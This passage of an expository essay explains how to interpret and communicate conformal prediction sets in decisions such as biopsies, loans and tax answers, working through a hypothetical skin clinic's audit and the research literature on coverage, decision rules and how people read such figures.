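| {malignant} | 90% | 66% |
| {benign, malignant} | 18% | 35% |

In the last row, the doctor gives benign 72 percent and malignant 18 percent. These are the only two possible diagnoses, so the probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but they add up to 90.

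Her reasoning would work if the method sorted the diagnoses into separate compartments and was right 90 percent of the time whichever compartment it named. The clinic's sets overlap, and their success rates differ. The correct calculation is Bayes' rule applied to sets and diagnoses together:

P(malignant ∣ set) = P(set and malignant) / P(set).

For {benign} this is 0.049/0.700, or 7 percent, which is the first row of the audit. The calculation doesn't use the coverage level.

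### Facts the model doesn't have

Seven percent is the right figure for someone who knows only the set, but the doctor has also talked to the patient. Hullman and colleagues point out that someone who knows more than the model should expect a probability based only on the model's information to be wrong for them. The doctor would lose most by deferring to the model if the photograph were uninformative and her own knowledge settled the diagnosis.

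Suppose the clinic's notes record whether the lesion had bled, which the photograph may not show. Of the 700 patients who received {benign}, 70 reported bleeding, and 28 of those (40 percent) had cancer. Of the other 630, 21 (3.3 percent) had cancer. Among these 700 patients, bleeding was about nine times as common in cancers as in benign lesions, so a record of bleeding multiplies the odds of cancer by about nine.

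If the clinic had no such record, the doctor might borrow a ratio from published studies. Those studies would compare all cancers with all benign lesions, not just those a model labeled benign. If lesions that bleed also tend to look worse in photographs, the model will already have flagged many of the bleeding cancers, so the ratio will be lower among patients whose prediction set is {benign}. A doctor who used the published ratio would then count some of the evidence twice.

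Outside knowledge is different from a second opinion on the same photograph. Hullman and colleagues cite studies in which people with no more information than a statistical model tended to predict worse than the model on average, at least for cases like those it was trained on. A doctor who overrules {benign} because she dislikes the look of the lesion may therefore do harm. Exceptions include the unpigmented lesions that this model always gets wrong. The clinic can find out whether overruling the model helps by having doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the set and splitting each row of the audit by that diagnosis. Hullman and colleagues describe the ideal as a forecast that remains correct given both the doctor's prediction and the model's.

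### How the case came to attention

The 7 percent also depends on who comes to the clinic. In the audit, 24.5 percent of malignant lesions and 81.4 percent of benign ones received {benign}. If those rates held elsewhere, 23 percent of patients with {benign} would have cancer at a referral center where half of all lesions are malignant, and 0.6 percent would in a screening program where 2 percent are malignant. The rates might well change too, since general practitioners tend to refer the harder cases. A doctor who knows her patient came through an unusual route should therefore be wary of the clinic's figure, even though the set is the same.

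A clinic can also select patients itself by acting only on informative sets, for example by sending everyone with both labels to a specialist and relying on the system for the rest. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024) observe in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* that this always raises the share of misses, because a set that lists every label always includes the right one. Here the share rises only from 10 to 11.8 percent. If the clinic used the system only to pick out patients with {malignant}, 34 percent of those sets would be wrong.

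The clinic can correct for this by controlling the false coverage rate, the expected share of misses among the selected sets. To keep it at 10 percent when 85 percent of patients have a single label, the clinic can allow misses for only 8.5 percent of all patients. This requires a stricter threshold, which turns some single labels into pairs, so fewer sets qualify and the allowance shrinks again. Gazin and colleagues give a procedure that makes the sets slightly larger and guarantees the rate among those that are still informative. The user decides what counts as informative. For example, a clinic worried about false alarms could select only sets that leave out benign, and the guarantee would then cover those sets.

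A second version of the procedure first excludes cases that are unlikely to yield an informative set, and can produce smaller sets than an uncorrected method. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) works out the best policy for someone who knows the true probabilities, but in practice these have to be estimated.

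The false coverage rate is still an average over everyone selected. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) aims for coverage given that a particular case was selected, which is closer to what a patient wants to know. But if the rule selects every case with a single-label set, even this guarantee averages over {benign} and {malignant} sets, although the doctor can see which one her patient received.

### When to stop revising

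Each revision uses a smaller part of the audit. The {benign} row has 700 patients, enough to put the chance of cancer between 5 and 9 percent. With 100 patients and the same rate, the interval would run from about 3 to 14 percent. If only six patients under 40 received {malignant} and three of them had cancer, the interval for that cell would run from about 19 to 81 percent, hardly better than no figure. In that case the doctor should go back to the 66 percent for the whole row, or blend the two. If she treats the row's figure as worth 20 patients, for instance, the blend is (0.66 × 20 + 3)/26, or 62 percent. The choice of 20 is a judgment, but it limits how far such a small group can move the figure.

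With many labels, each row contains too few cases. Seven diagnoses allow 128 sets, and a clinic will see most of them rarely or never. A common fallback, which Braun and colleagues list among existing checks, is to group sets by size, but this can hide the difference that matters most. At the skin clinic, it would merge the 93 percent for {benign} and the 66 percent for {malignant} into a single 88 percent. Grouping sets by whether they contain any malignant condition would probably be more useful to a doctor.

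A subset found by searching the results needs more caution. After the audit, anyone can define the group of patients whose sets were wrong, and coverage in that group is zero. Like the odd numbers on Fisher's die, this group is relevant, but nobody could have recognized it beforehand. A search through many groups can also find low coverage by chance, as with the 20 groups of 40 patients in the third section. Casella adds that poor performance on a recognizable subset may be an empty criticism if the subset isn't a meaningful group to reason from.

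The more easily luck could have produced a pattern found by searching, the more the clinic should discount it. If the clinic finds that {benign} did badly for left-handed patients with Tuesday appointments, it should keep using the 7 percent error rate until new patients confirm the pattern. If it instead finds that all 49 missed cancers were unpigmented and none of the 651 benign lesions was, the doctor should stop trusting {benign} for unpigmented lesions right away. A perfect split on one simple feature is far too unlikely to be luck, even after a search through thousands of features, and this one has a plausible medical explanation. The clinic would need more patients only to estimate how close to zero the success rate is for these lesions.

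## Deciding on a single case

According to the clinic's audit, a patient whose prediction set is {benign} has a 7 percent chance of cancer, and the doctor has to decide whether to take a biopsy. Suppose that a biopsy carries a loss of 1, covering its pain, scar and laboratory fee, that a missed cancer carries a loss of 50, and that a biopsy always finds a cancer in time to prevent that loss. If p is the chance of cancer, skipping the biopsy has an expected loss of 50p, while taking it has a loss of 1. These are equal at p = 1/50, so the doctor should skip the biopsy only when the chance of cancer is below 2 percent. At 7 percent, skipping has an expected loss of 3.5, so the biopsy is the right choice even though the set excludes malignancy.

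Of the 700 patients in the audit who received {benign}, a biopsy would have found nothing in 651. Hullman and colleagues warn against judging decisions by how individual cases turn out, because a good decision can have a disappointing result. The total loss would have been 700 if all 700 patients had biopsies and 49 × 50, or 2,450, if none did.

### Finding the point where the choice flips

The same calculation works for any choice between acting and not acting. Let b be the extra cost of acting on someone who didn't need it, and m the extra cost of failing to act on someone who did. The choice flips at

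p* = b / (b + m).

For the biopsy, b is 1 and m is 49, because a patient with cancer also bears the burden of the biopsy. Once the doctor knows the flip point, she can often decide without settling which probability is right.

1. Write down what each action costs under each possible diagnosis, and work out the flip point.
2. Collect the figures that someone could reasonably defend for this patient, with their margins of error.
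3. If they all lie on the same side of the flip point, take the action that they favor. If they lie on both sides, the choice depends on which figure is right, and the doctor needs a reason to prefer one.

Suppose the 75-year-old woman with the scalp lesion receives {benign}. The sets were wrong for between 5 and 22 percent of patients in the groups she belongs to, and the audit gives an error rate of 7 percent for her set. All of these rates are above the 2 percent threshold for a biopsy, so she should have one whichever rate the doctor uses.

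If a wrong decision had different consequences, deciding for the same patient might require a more exact figure. The table uses the audit's split of {benign} patients by whether their lesion had bled.

| Cost of a missed cancer | Flip point | No bleeding (3.3%) | Bleeding unknown (7%) | Bleeding (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 biopsies | 2% | Biopsy | Biopsy | Biopsy |
| 20 biopsies | 5% | Skip | Biopsy | Biopsy |
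| 10 biopsies | 10% | Skip | Skip | Biopsy |

The 50 is a guess, so it also helps to calculate the ratio at which the decision would change. At a 7 percent chance of cancer, the biopsy is right if missing a cancer is more than about 14 times as bad as doing a biopsy. Two doctors who put the ratio at 30 and at 100 can therefore still agree to biopsy this patient.

### What coverage leaves open

The 90 percent coverage level alone isn't enough to decide whether to biopsy a patient, because it doesn't distinguish a missed cancer from a false alarm. Suppose two clinics match the audit in coverage, share of malignant lesions and the number of patients who receive each set. At one, all 100 wrong sets label benign lesions {malignant}, so nobody with {benign} has cancer and the doctor can safely skip those biopsies. At the other, 75 of the 100 wrong sets label cancers {benign}. Nearly 11 percent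 of the patients with that set have cancer, so they all need a biopsy.

A set with several labels also doesn't show which is more likely. The audit found cancer in 35 percent of patients whose set was {benign, malignant}, but the set would look the same if the figure were 1 percent. Even a ranking of the labels wouldn't be enough to make a decision without knowing how harmful each mistake would be. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, a doctor thinks psoriasis is more likely than melanoma but may still be right to follow up as if it were melanoma, because a delay could be so harmful.

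### Rules for acting on a set

To minimize expected loss, a doctor needs a probability for each diagnosis. If the probabilities are calibrated, acting as though they were correct gives the lowest average loss of any policy based on them alone. A prediction set contains no probabilities, so a doctor who has only the set needs a different rule.

Under the worst-case rule, we choose the action whose largest possible loss, considering only the labels in the set, is smallest. If the set is {benign}, skipping the biopsy has a loss of 0 and doing it has a loss of 1, so we skip it. We do the biopsy if the set is {malignant} or contains both labels.

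Suppose the doctor knows only the sets and their marginal coverage. Many populations would fit that information, and she wants a policy that does as well as possible in the worst of them. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the worst-case rule is the best such policy if α is below 0.5.

The result depends on what "doing well" means. Kiyani and colleagues measure it by value at risk, the level of benefit that a decision reaches with at least a chosen probability. In the clinic, each patient gets a promise that her loss won't exceed some limit, and the promises must hold for 90 percent of patients. The aim is to make these limits as low as possible on average.

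Under the worst-case rule, the clinic promises a loss of 0 to patients with {benign} and a loss of 1 to everyone else. In the audit, these promises would have held for 951 of 1,000 patients, well above the required 900. The rule would have missed cancer in the other 49. The total loss would have been 2,750, with 2,450 from the missed cancers and 300 from biopsies, whereas a biopsy for everyone would have given a total loss of 1,000. The rule would make the same choices if the loss from a missed cancer were 5,000, because value at risk ignores how bad the worst 10 percent of outcomes are.

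The guarantee is also still an average over patients and calibration sets. Kiyani and colleagues design sets around the consequences of the decision, and their best sets deliberately give some patients more coverage than others, which is allowed because only the average has to reach 90 percent. A patient may get much less if covering her case would lead to a much worse decision, so it would be especially misleading to tell her that she has 90 percent coverage.

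Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four possible actions. A policy that maximized expected benefit using calibrated probabilities took no action for over 60 percent of patients with COVID-19. Their method lowered that share to below 10 percent at α = 0.02 and reduced the average benefit by less than 5 percent.

The values used in the experiment explain much of this result, so it is weaker evidence against maximizing expected benefit than it looks. Taking no action was worth 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while further tests were worth 4 and 8, respectively. If those are the only two possibilities, testing is better only when the chance of COVID-19 exceeds 43 percent. Few doctors would accept a threshold that high, and if a missed infection is a disaster, the values should reflect that.

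Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, repeated the experiment with severe mistakes made ten times as costly, which lowers that flip point to about 6 percent. The method of Kiyani and colleagues then did much worse at higher values of α. Wang and Dobriban's own rule nearly eliminated the critical mistakes, and its average loss almost matched that of the policy based on calibrated probabilities. Their rule adds the possible loss outside the set to the worst loss inside it:

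worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside).

The second term applies only if the loss outside the prediction set is larger than the loss inside it. For a patient whose prediction set is {benign}, with α = 0.1, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Loss if skipped | Loss if taken | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case within the set | 0 | 1 | Skip |
| Wang and Dobriban | 5 | 1 | Biopsy |
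| Expected loss at 7 percent | 3.5 | 1 | Biopsy |

Wang and Dobriban's rule makes sense for a doctor who has a set and no audit. Its derivation assumes individual coverage, but in practice they apply it to sets with only marginal coverage, so the 10 percent in the calculation is not a limit on one patient's risk. That figure is cautious for {benign}, which was wrong 7 percent of the time, but too low for {malignant}, which was wrong 34 percent of the time.

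The error rate for {malignant} would matter a great deal if the clinic operated on those patients without a biopsy first. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* that an average over all patients can make a risky action look acceptable because safer decisions for other patients offset it. They require the sets to reach the stated coverage separately among the patients who receive each action. This is harder than ordinary group coverage because the sets determine the actions, so changing the sets changes the groups. On two real data sets, their method had fewer misses for each action than earlier methods, with comparable benefit.

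At the skin clinic, this requirement would rule out immediate surgery based on the current {malignant} sets. It wouldn't correct the decision to skip biopsies for {benign}, since those sets are right 93 percent of the time and already meet a 90 percent requirement. To correct that decision, the clinic would have to require 98 percent, the level its costs imply. Even then, the guarantee would hold only on average across everyone who received the same action.

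### When the action changes the outcome

The cream a doctor prescribes may affect whether a lesion heals within six weeks, though not whether it is benign or malignant. When the outcome depends on her choice, a single prediction set can't describe it before she has chosen. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, use a separate set for each action. The doctor then chooses the action whose set has the least bad worst outcome.

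Even if each action's sets have 90 percent coverage, the sets for the actions chosen can have less. Suppose cream A's set is {healed} for one tenth of patients, cream B's set is {healed} for a different tenth, and all the other sets contain both "healed" and "not healed". If the {healed} sets are always wrong, each cream's sets still have 90 percent coverage. But the doctor always picks a cream whose set is {healed} when there is one, so a fifth of her patients receive a cream whose set is wrong, and coverage for the treatments she prescribes is 80 percent.

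Zheng and Jin therefore require coverage of the outcome of whichever action is chosen using the prediction sets. They first use past data to fix a policy, then calibrate on other past cases in which the person happened to receive the action the policy recommends. They give a case more weight if that action was unlikely for someone with that person's features.

In simulations, Zheng and Jin's method met its coverage target, while the method of Kiyani and colleagues, which ignores the effect of the action, fell slightly short. Zheng and Jin also tested both methods on data from 64,000 customers of a retailer that had sent promotional e-mails to a random two thirds of them. Both methods met the target, and separate sets gave a higher guaranteed benefit on average, though the benefit people actually receive may differ from the guaranteed one. Doctors in a clinic, however, don't prescribe creams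 at random. If they chose for reasons that the records don't show, the weights would be wrong and the coverage might be too.

### The hospital's total and the patient's one loss

A hospital that skipped the biopsy for 700 patients whose prediction set was {benign} would expect to miss about 49 cancers. If the cases are independent, the number would fall between 36 and 62 about 95 percent of the time, so the hospital could plan for it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that probabilities are useful over a finite set of predictions if they are calibrated on that set, and it treats maximizing expected utility as a special case. The hospital's 700 predictions are such a set. A lender with thousands of loans can likewise set an interest rate that covers the expected number of defaults.

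The patient has only one lesion, so if she skips the biopsy, she will lose either nothing or 50, not the average of 3.5. If she loses 50, the 651 people for whom skipping goes well can't share the loss. Hullman and colleagues mention another advantage of deciding for many people. A doctor who is unsure of the best policy can hedge by varying her advice across similar patients. A single patient can't hedge this way, because she either has a biopsy or doesn't.

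She can still use expected loss, because standard decision theory allows the 50 to reflect how bad the outcome would be for the person who has to live with it. But the hospital shouldn't substitute its own losses for hers. Suppose a missed cancer costs the hospital only 12 times as much as a biopsy, counting later treatment and compensation. Its flip point would be 8.3 percent, so at a 7 percent chance of cancer it would save money by skipping a biopsy that the patient should have. Losses also differ in lending, where an applicant who is wrongly refused may lose a home and the lender loses some interest.

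Pooling also has limits for the hospital, because errors can share a cause. If a new camera makes the model miss every melanoma for a month, adding more patients doesn't average out the misses.

A common reply is that the institution and the individual don't really disagree, because each person, before knowing her own case, would choose a policy with good averages. This works well for the 700 patients with {benign} if none of them knows anything more about her lesion. Each faces the same 7 percent risk and would choose a policy of biopsy, which also has the lowest total loss when a missed cancer counts as a loss of 50.

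The reply fails when people already know which group they are in. Suppose a milder condition, where a missed case is as bad as 10 biopsies. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have the unpigmented lesions that always wrongly receive {benign}. Among the other 950, relying on the sets misses no cancers and leads to 300 biopsies. The total harm is equivalent to 50 × 10 + 300 = 800 biopsies, which is less than the 1,000 needed to test everyone. Someone who knew nothing about her own lesion would therefore choose to rely on the sets, but a woman who can see that hers is unpigmented would choose a biopsy, because the sets would miss her case and that is 10 times as bad.

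A defender of the average who asks her to decide as if she didn't know these facts about herself is appealing to fairness, and is no longer showing that the policy serves her own interests. The request also doesn't settle which facts she should ignore, which is the reference class problem again. If she ignores her pigment but not her age, she gets a different average than if she ignores both.

In this example, the clinic can avoid the conflict by biopsying everyone with an unpigmented lesion and relying on the sets for the rest, at a total cost of 350. This is harder when an institution must apply one rule to everyone, or when protecting one group means larger sets for the others. In those cases the institution may still have good reasons for its policy, but it can't claim that the people who do badly under it would have chosen it for themselves.

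### When the figure is too weak

If the defensible figures lie on both sides of the flip point, the doctor can look for more evidence, ask for a wider set, refer the patient or set the model aside. She can weigh the drawbacks of each option against its benefits.

**More evidence.** Hullman and colleagues treat gathering information as an action with its own loss, and measure the value of information by how much it lowers the expected loss. Suppose missing a cancer is as bad as doing 20 biopsies. Without knowing about bleeding, the doctor would biopsy all 700 patients with {benign}, for a loss of 700. If she asks, she can biopsy only the 70 whose lesions bled. She then misses 21 cancers among the rest, for a total loss of 70 + 420, or 490. Asking therefore lowers the loss by 210 biopsies, or 0.3 per patient, which is well worth a minute of her time. If missing a cancer is as bad as doing 50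 biopsies, the answer has no value for this decision, because patients without bleeding still have a 3.3 percent chance of cancer and need the biopsy anyway.

At 99 percent coverage, the sets are wider and leave out the true diagnosis for at most 1 percent of all patients. If half of all patients still receive {benign}, at most 2 percent of them have cancer, which is just low enough to justify skipping the biopsy. If only a third receive it, the limit is 3 percent, which is too high. The clinic would do better to calibrate on malignant cases alone, since missed cancers are the errors with a loss of 50. If the sets include "malignant" for 99 percent of cancers, and 20 percent of patients have cancer, then 0.2 percent of all patients have a cancer that their set leaves out. The clinic could then skip the biopsy for {benign} as long as at least a tenth of its patients received that set.

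At that level, more patients receive both labels and have a biopsy they don't need. The clinic would also need at least 99 past cancers to set a threshold that could exclude anything. A wider set moves some patients out of the group that the clinic reassures, but it doesn't lower anyone's chance of having cancer.

**A referral.** Suppose a visit to a specialist counts as 0.4 of a biopsy. The specialist sees all 700 patients with {benign}, catches 44 of the 49 cancers and also sends 130 of the 651 benign cases for a biopsy. The visits count as 280 biopsies, the biopsies as 174 and the five missed cancers as 250. These add up to 704, slightly more than the 700 for a biopsy for everyone, even though the specialist is quite accurate. A referral is the better choice only if each visit counts for less or the specialist misses fewer cancers. The specialist's accuracy on ordinary patients may be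 a poor guide to accuracy on these patients, because a cancer that looked benign to the model may look benign to a person too. Long waiting lists would further harm patients who do have cancer.

**Without the model**, the doctor falls back on what she already knew, which for a typical patient is a 20 percent chance of cancer. Her own judgment of the photograph also has an error rate, which the clinic may never have measured. Suppose each biopsy counts as a loss of 1 and each missed cancer as a loss of 10. Without the model, she would biopsy all 1,000 patients in the audit, for a total loss of 1,000. With it, she would skip the 700 with {benign}, and the total loss would be 790, which is 210 lower.

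If a missed cancer counts as a loss of 50, the chance of cancer is above the flip point whichever set a patient receives, so every patient needs a biopsy with or without the model. The clinic could still use the sets to decide whom to see first. The same model would be much more useful in the previous section's screening program, where 2 percent of lesions are malignant and only 0.6 percent of people who receive the set {benign} would have cancer. Skipping their biopsies would reduce the total loss per 1,000 people from 1,000 to about 443.

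## Telling people what the coverage level means

A doctor who recommends a biopsy even though the prediction set was {benign} has to explain the recommendation to a patient who may have seen "90 percent" on the screen. Researchers disagree about how much the patient can learn about her own case from that figure.

### The dispute over personalized uncertainty

In a 2023 *Nature Medicine* commentary, *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues start from a patient who asks a clinician, "Are you sure?" They argue that a model with good average accuracy can't reliably answer this, because patients differ in drug metabolism, symptoms and prognosis. They want clinical AI to show how uncertain its prediction is for each patient, and they recommend conformal prediction for this. In their example, a patient with a headache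 receives a shortlist of possible diagnoses instead of "most likely migraine". They call the result "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual".

Jessica Hullman's 2024 blog post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, uses this commentary as its example of a misconception. In a reply to a reader, she explained that people see the method use facts about a case to build the set and wrongly conclude that the coverage level holds for cases with exactly those facts. Hullman and colleagues repeated the criticism in 2025 and compared the mistake to reading a 95 percent confidence level as the chance that one particular interval contains the true value.

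Hullman is right about the guarantee. Banerji and colleagues claim in their commentary that new tools produce personalized measures of uncertainty, but they cite a 2012 paper in which Vovk proves that individual coverage is impossible without further assumptions. They also write that an over-confident model will produce a long list of diagnoses, but the skin clinic's model is confidently wrong about unpigmented lesions and still lists only one diagnosis for them.

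The commentary is still right that doctors need to know when the model is uncertain. A set with two labels shows that this photograph is hard to classify, which a single answer would not reveal. In the clinic's audit, patients whose set contained both labels had cancer about five times as often as those whose set was {benign}.

Another of the commentary's examples is less convincing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, automated sepsis alerts gave so many false alarms that some hospitals switched them off. Banerji and colleagues use this to show why uncertainty matters. But the new disease also meant that new patients were no longer exchangeable with past ones, so ordinary conformal prediction would have lost its guarantee too. Hullman warns that methods designed for such changes still need assumptions about the kind of change to expect.

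*Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025) is a later review of the field by all four of the commentary's authors and twelve others. It describes the statistical frameworks for rigorous personalized assessments as "currently incomplete", which is much closer to Hullman's position.

Hullman also warns against the opposite mistake. Some skeptical papers point out that prediction sets can be unreliable for subgroups or after the population changes, but treat this as true of every conformal method. Some methods do guarantee coverage for named groups or for each diagnosis. If the clinic has calibrated separately for patients under 25, a doctor would also misinform a young patient by telling her that the figure has nothing to do with people her age.

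Most clinical prediction models give a patient one risk figure. Riley, Martin and colleagues argue separately that doctors should also see how uncertain that figure is. For the patient with {benign}, this would mean giving the 7 percent with its range of 5 to 9 percent. The doctor would have to explain that the range shows uncertainty about the group's rate and is not a range for the patient's own risk.

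### How people read intervals and prediction sets

The comparison with confidence intervals rests on a survey of 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers, reported in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014). Each participant read that a professor had calculated a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, then marked six statements as true or false. All six were false by the strict definition. One was that the true average has a 95 percent probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4, which 59 percent of the researchers accepted, as did 58 percent of the first-year students, who had not yet studied statistical inference. On average, the researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements, and only 3 percent rejected all six.

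These results may overstate how many people hold the wrong belief. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would accept three on average and reject all six about 1.6 percent of the time, so the survey can't easily separate people with a firm wrong belief from people who guessed. Miller and Ulrich objected in 2015 that respondents may have understood the statements differently than intended. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues defended their conclusion the same year in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*. Even if the results are overstated, research experience didn't teach people to reject the single-case interpretation, so a clinic shouldn't expect a footnote about "marginal coverage" to prevent that interpretation.

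Experiments with prediction sets have mostly tested whether the sets help people answer correctly. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) recruited 450 people online for their main experiment and gave each person one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs, judging the emotion in a comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's top three answers, and some saw conformal sets with the same coverage as the top three. In every task, participants who saw conformal sets were more accurate than those who saw the top three answers. In the emotion task, they were right 59 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the top-three group.

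In the emotion task, participants saw the message "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the labels. This presents an average over many comments as the probability for the comment on the screen. Participants chose an answer from the set 92 percent of the time. In the other two tasks, the rate was also within about a point of the stated level.

The match doesn't show that people understood the figure. A participant who believed that every set had a 92 percent chance of being right, and knew nothing else, would do best to choose from the set every time. Those who sometimes chose an answer outside the set were probably using their own reading of the comment. Participants were also told the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn from experience how far to trust the sets, which a patient with one lesion can't do.

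*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 600 people each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. They saw either no predictions, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set. Overall accuracy was 41 percent without predictions and between 63 and 66 percent with any of the three displays.

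For hard images of the kind the model was trained on, people with conformal sets were right about 74 percent of the time when the set was relatively small and 53 percent when it was large. For the hardest images, which the researchers had deliberately degraded, the large sets averaged about 91 labels and contained the right one 90 percent of the time. People who saw those sets were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for people who saw no predictions. A high coverage level therefore doesn't guarantee that the set will help the person who reads it.

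Participants also used the sets in different ways. About 39 percent of those given conformal sets said they looked at the predictions first and then judged them, while about 23 percent formed their own view first and then checked whether it was in the set. A doctor who forms her view first may take {benign} as confirmation, although both judgments come from the same photograph.

### Equal coverage and unequal help

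One possible remedy for lower coverage in one group is to bring every group to 90 percent and tell everyone the same figure. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues tested this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) with another 600 people, who judged a person's occupation from a photograph or a biography, or emotion from a voice. For each group of people in the material, the researchers compared the odds of a correct answer with and without prediction sets. The table shows the improvement for the group that gained most divided by the improvement for the group that gained least, so 1 means the sets helped all groups equally.

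| Task and groups | One threshold for everyone | Equal coverage for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph, by age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography, by sex | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotion from a voice, by sex | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Giving every group the same coverage made the help people got from the lists more uneven across groups in every task. To reach 90 percent coverage for a group on which the model is less accurate, the method has to list more labels, and people choose less accurately from longer lists. In the photograph task, the largest difference in average set size between age groups rose from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. With equal coverage, participants' odds of being right about older people were 9 percent lower than with no help, although this drop could be due to chance.

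Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving groups sets of similar size instead, but their results only partly support this. In the biography task, a third method gave men and women sets whose average sizes differed by 0.01 labels, yet its ratio was 1.34, as high as with equal coverage. Sets of equal size would also leave coverage unequal, so an institution that used them couldn't honestly quote one coverage figure to everyone.

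Some systems go further and make people choose from the set. In the experiment in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), people under this restriction did better than those who could choose any answer. But in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) point out that the restriction harms anyone who would have been right alone but whose answer is not in the set. They offer a method that keeps such harm below a chosen rate, but find that reducing harm also lowers accuracy. At the skin clinic, a doctor who recognized an unpigmented cancer would have to call it benign, so patients should know whether the doctor can overrule the system.

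The experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by both of Cresswell's teams can't settle which sentence a doctor should use. They measured accuracy and how people used the sets, but not whether participants took the stated level to be the chance for the case on the screen. The participants were also members of the public sorting images, text and sound, not patients with something at stake.

### A sentence for the clinic's patient

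A useful explanation includes the group, the frequency as a count, the number of cases behind it and what is unknown about this person. A count such as "49 of 700" makes the group harder to leave out than "90 percent" does, because readers need to know who the 700 were. The number of cases matters because a figure based on ten patients can be far off. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* calls for communication standards that make clear what people can expect from such a system. The three wordings below are untested suggestions.

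Here is what the doctor should avoid saying to the patient whose set is {benign}:

> "The system is 90 percent sure that your lesion is benign."

The 90 percent is the coverage for all patients, not the model's confidence in this lesion or the success rate for {benign}, which was 93 percent in the audit. The doctor could say this instead:

> "The system labeled your photograph benign. We followed 1,000 of our patients until we knew their diagnosis. The system gave 700 of them the same result as you, and 49 of them had cancer. It uses only the photograph, so its result doesn't account for whether your lesion has bled. I can't tell yet whether you are like the 49 or the other 651. Missing a cancer would be serious, so I recommend a biopsy."

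If the patient then says that the lesion has bled, the doctor should switch to the smaller group, in which 28 of 70 had cancer, and add that with so few patients the true rate could be from about 30 to 50 in 100. She shouldn't say that a set with one label means the lesion is of a familiar kind. Hullman warns about papers that make a similar mistake by describing the conformal score as a measure of how unusual a case is.

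A clinic without an audit can tell patients less. It can say that it set up the system with 999 past patients, that the list of diagnoses should include the right one for roughly 880 to 920 of every 1,000 similar patients, and that it hasn't checked how often the single label "benign" is right. If the doctor knows that the system fails on the patient's kind of lesion, she should say so and leave out the average.

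### A sentence for a loan applicant

Suppose a lender's model predicts whether applicants will repay, and the lender has records of 5,000 finished loans. The prediction sets contained the true outcome for 4,500 of them. For 200 borrowers the set was {default}, though the lender had approved their loans anyway, and 70 of the 200 defaulted. A new applicant also receives {default}. This would mislead him:

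> "Our system predicts with 90 percent confidence that you will default."

Of the borrowers with the same result, 65 percent repaid. The sentence takes the coverage for all 5,000 loans, most of which the borrowers repaid, and turns it into an accusation against one applicant. A fairer version would be:

> "We compared your application with 5,000 past loans. Our system predicted that 200 of those borrowers would default; 70 did, and 130 repaid. We had approved all of these loans, so the figures may not fit applicants we would normally refuse. The system has no information about why you missed two payments last year. If there is a reason, we would like to hear it before we decide."

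The warning about past decisions matters because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If loan officers approved those 200 because they saw something reassuring in the files, the default rate among all applicants with {default} could be well above 35 percent. An honest explanation therefore has to admit uncertainty in both directions. Any legal duty to give reasons for a refusal is separate, and this wording may not satisfy it.

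### A sentence for a user of a question-answering system

Suppose a system for tax questions gives a list of possible answers. Tax advisers wrote 1,200 test questions, and the list contained the right answer to 1,080 of them. For the 300 questions where the list had three answers, it contained the right one 252 times, or 84 percent. A user asks about rent from a house abroad, gets three answers and reads:

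> "There is a 90 percent probability that the answer is one of these."

The figure is too high for lists of three, even on the advisers' questions. It also assumes that the user's question resembles theirs, which is doubtful if the advisers wrote clear questions and the user left out a fact that changes the answer. The screen could say:

> "Here are three possible answers. In a test on 1,200 questions written by tax advisers, the system gave three answers each to 300 questions, and the right answer was among them for 252 of those questions. The test had no questions about property abroad, so we don't know how well the system answers yours. The right answer may not be listed here, so we recommend checking the official guidance before you file."

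The overall 90 percent is more useful to someone who asks many questions of the tested kind, because about 90 percent of their lists will contain the right answer. But if the misses are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten lists will lack it. The screen should be worded so that a frequent user doesn't think the 90 percent applies to a whole tax return.

### Testing the wording

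An institution can test whether people understand these sentences before it adopts them. The clinic could randomly give half of its volunteers the "90 percent sure" sentence and the other half the version with counts. It would then ask each volunteer for the chance that a patient with this result has cancer, and for the chance if the lesion had also bled. Someone who answers 10 percent both times has probably read the coverage level as a fact about the individual. Someone who answers about 7 percent and then a higher figure has understood that the number describes a group and that new information can change it. The clinic should also ask what the volunteers would do next, since people could understand a wording and still be frightened away from a biopsy they need.

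## How regulators and courts treat group figures in individual decisions

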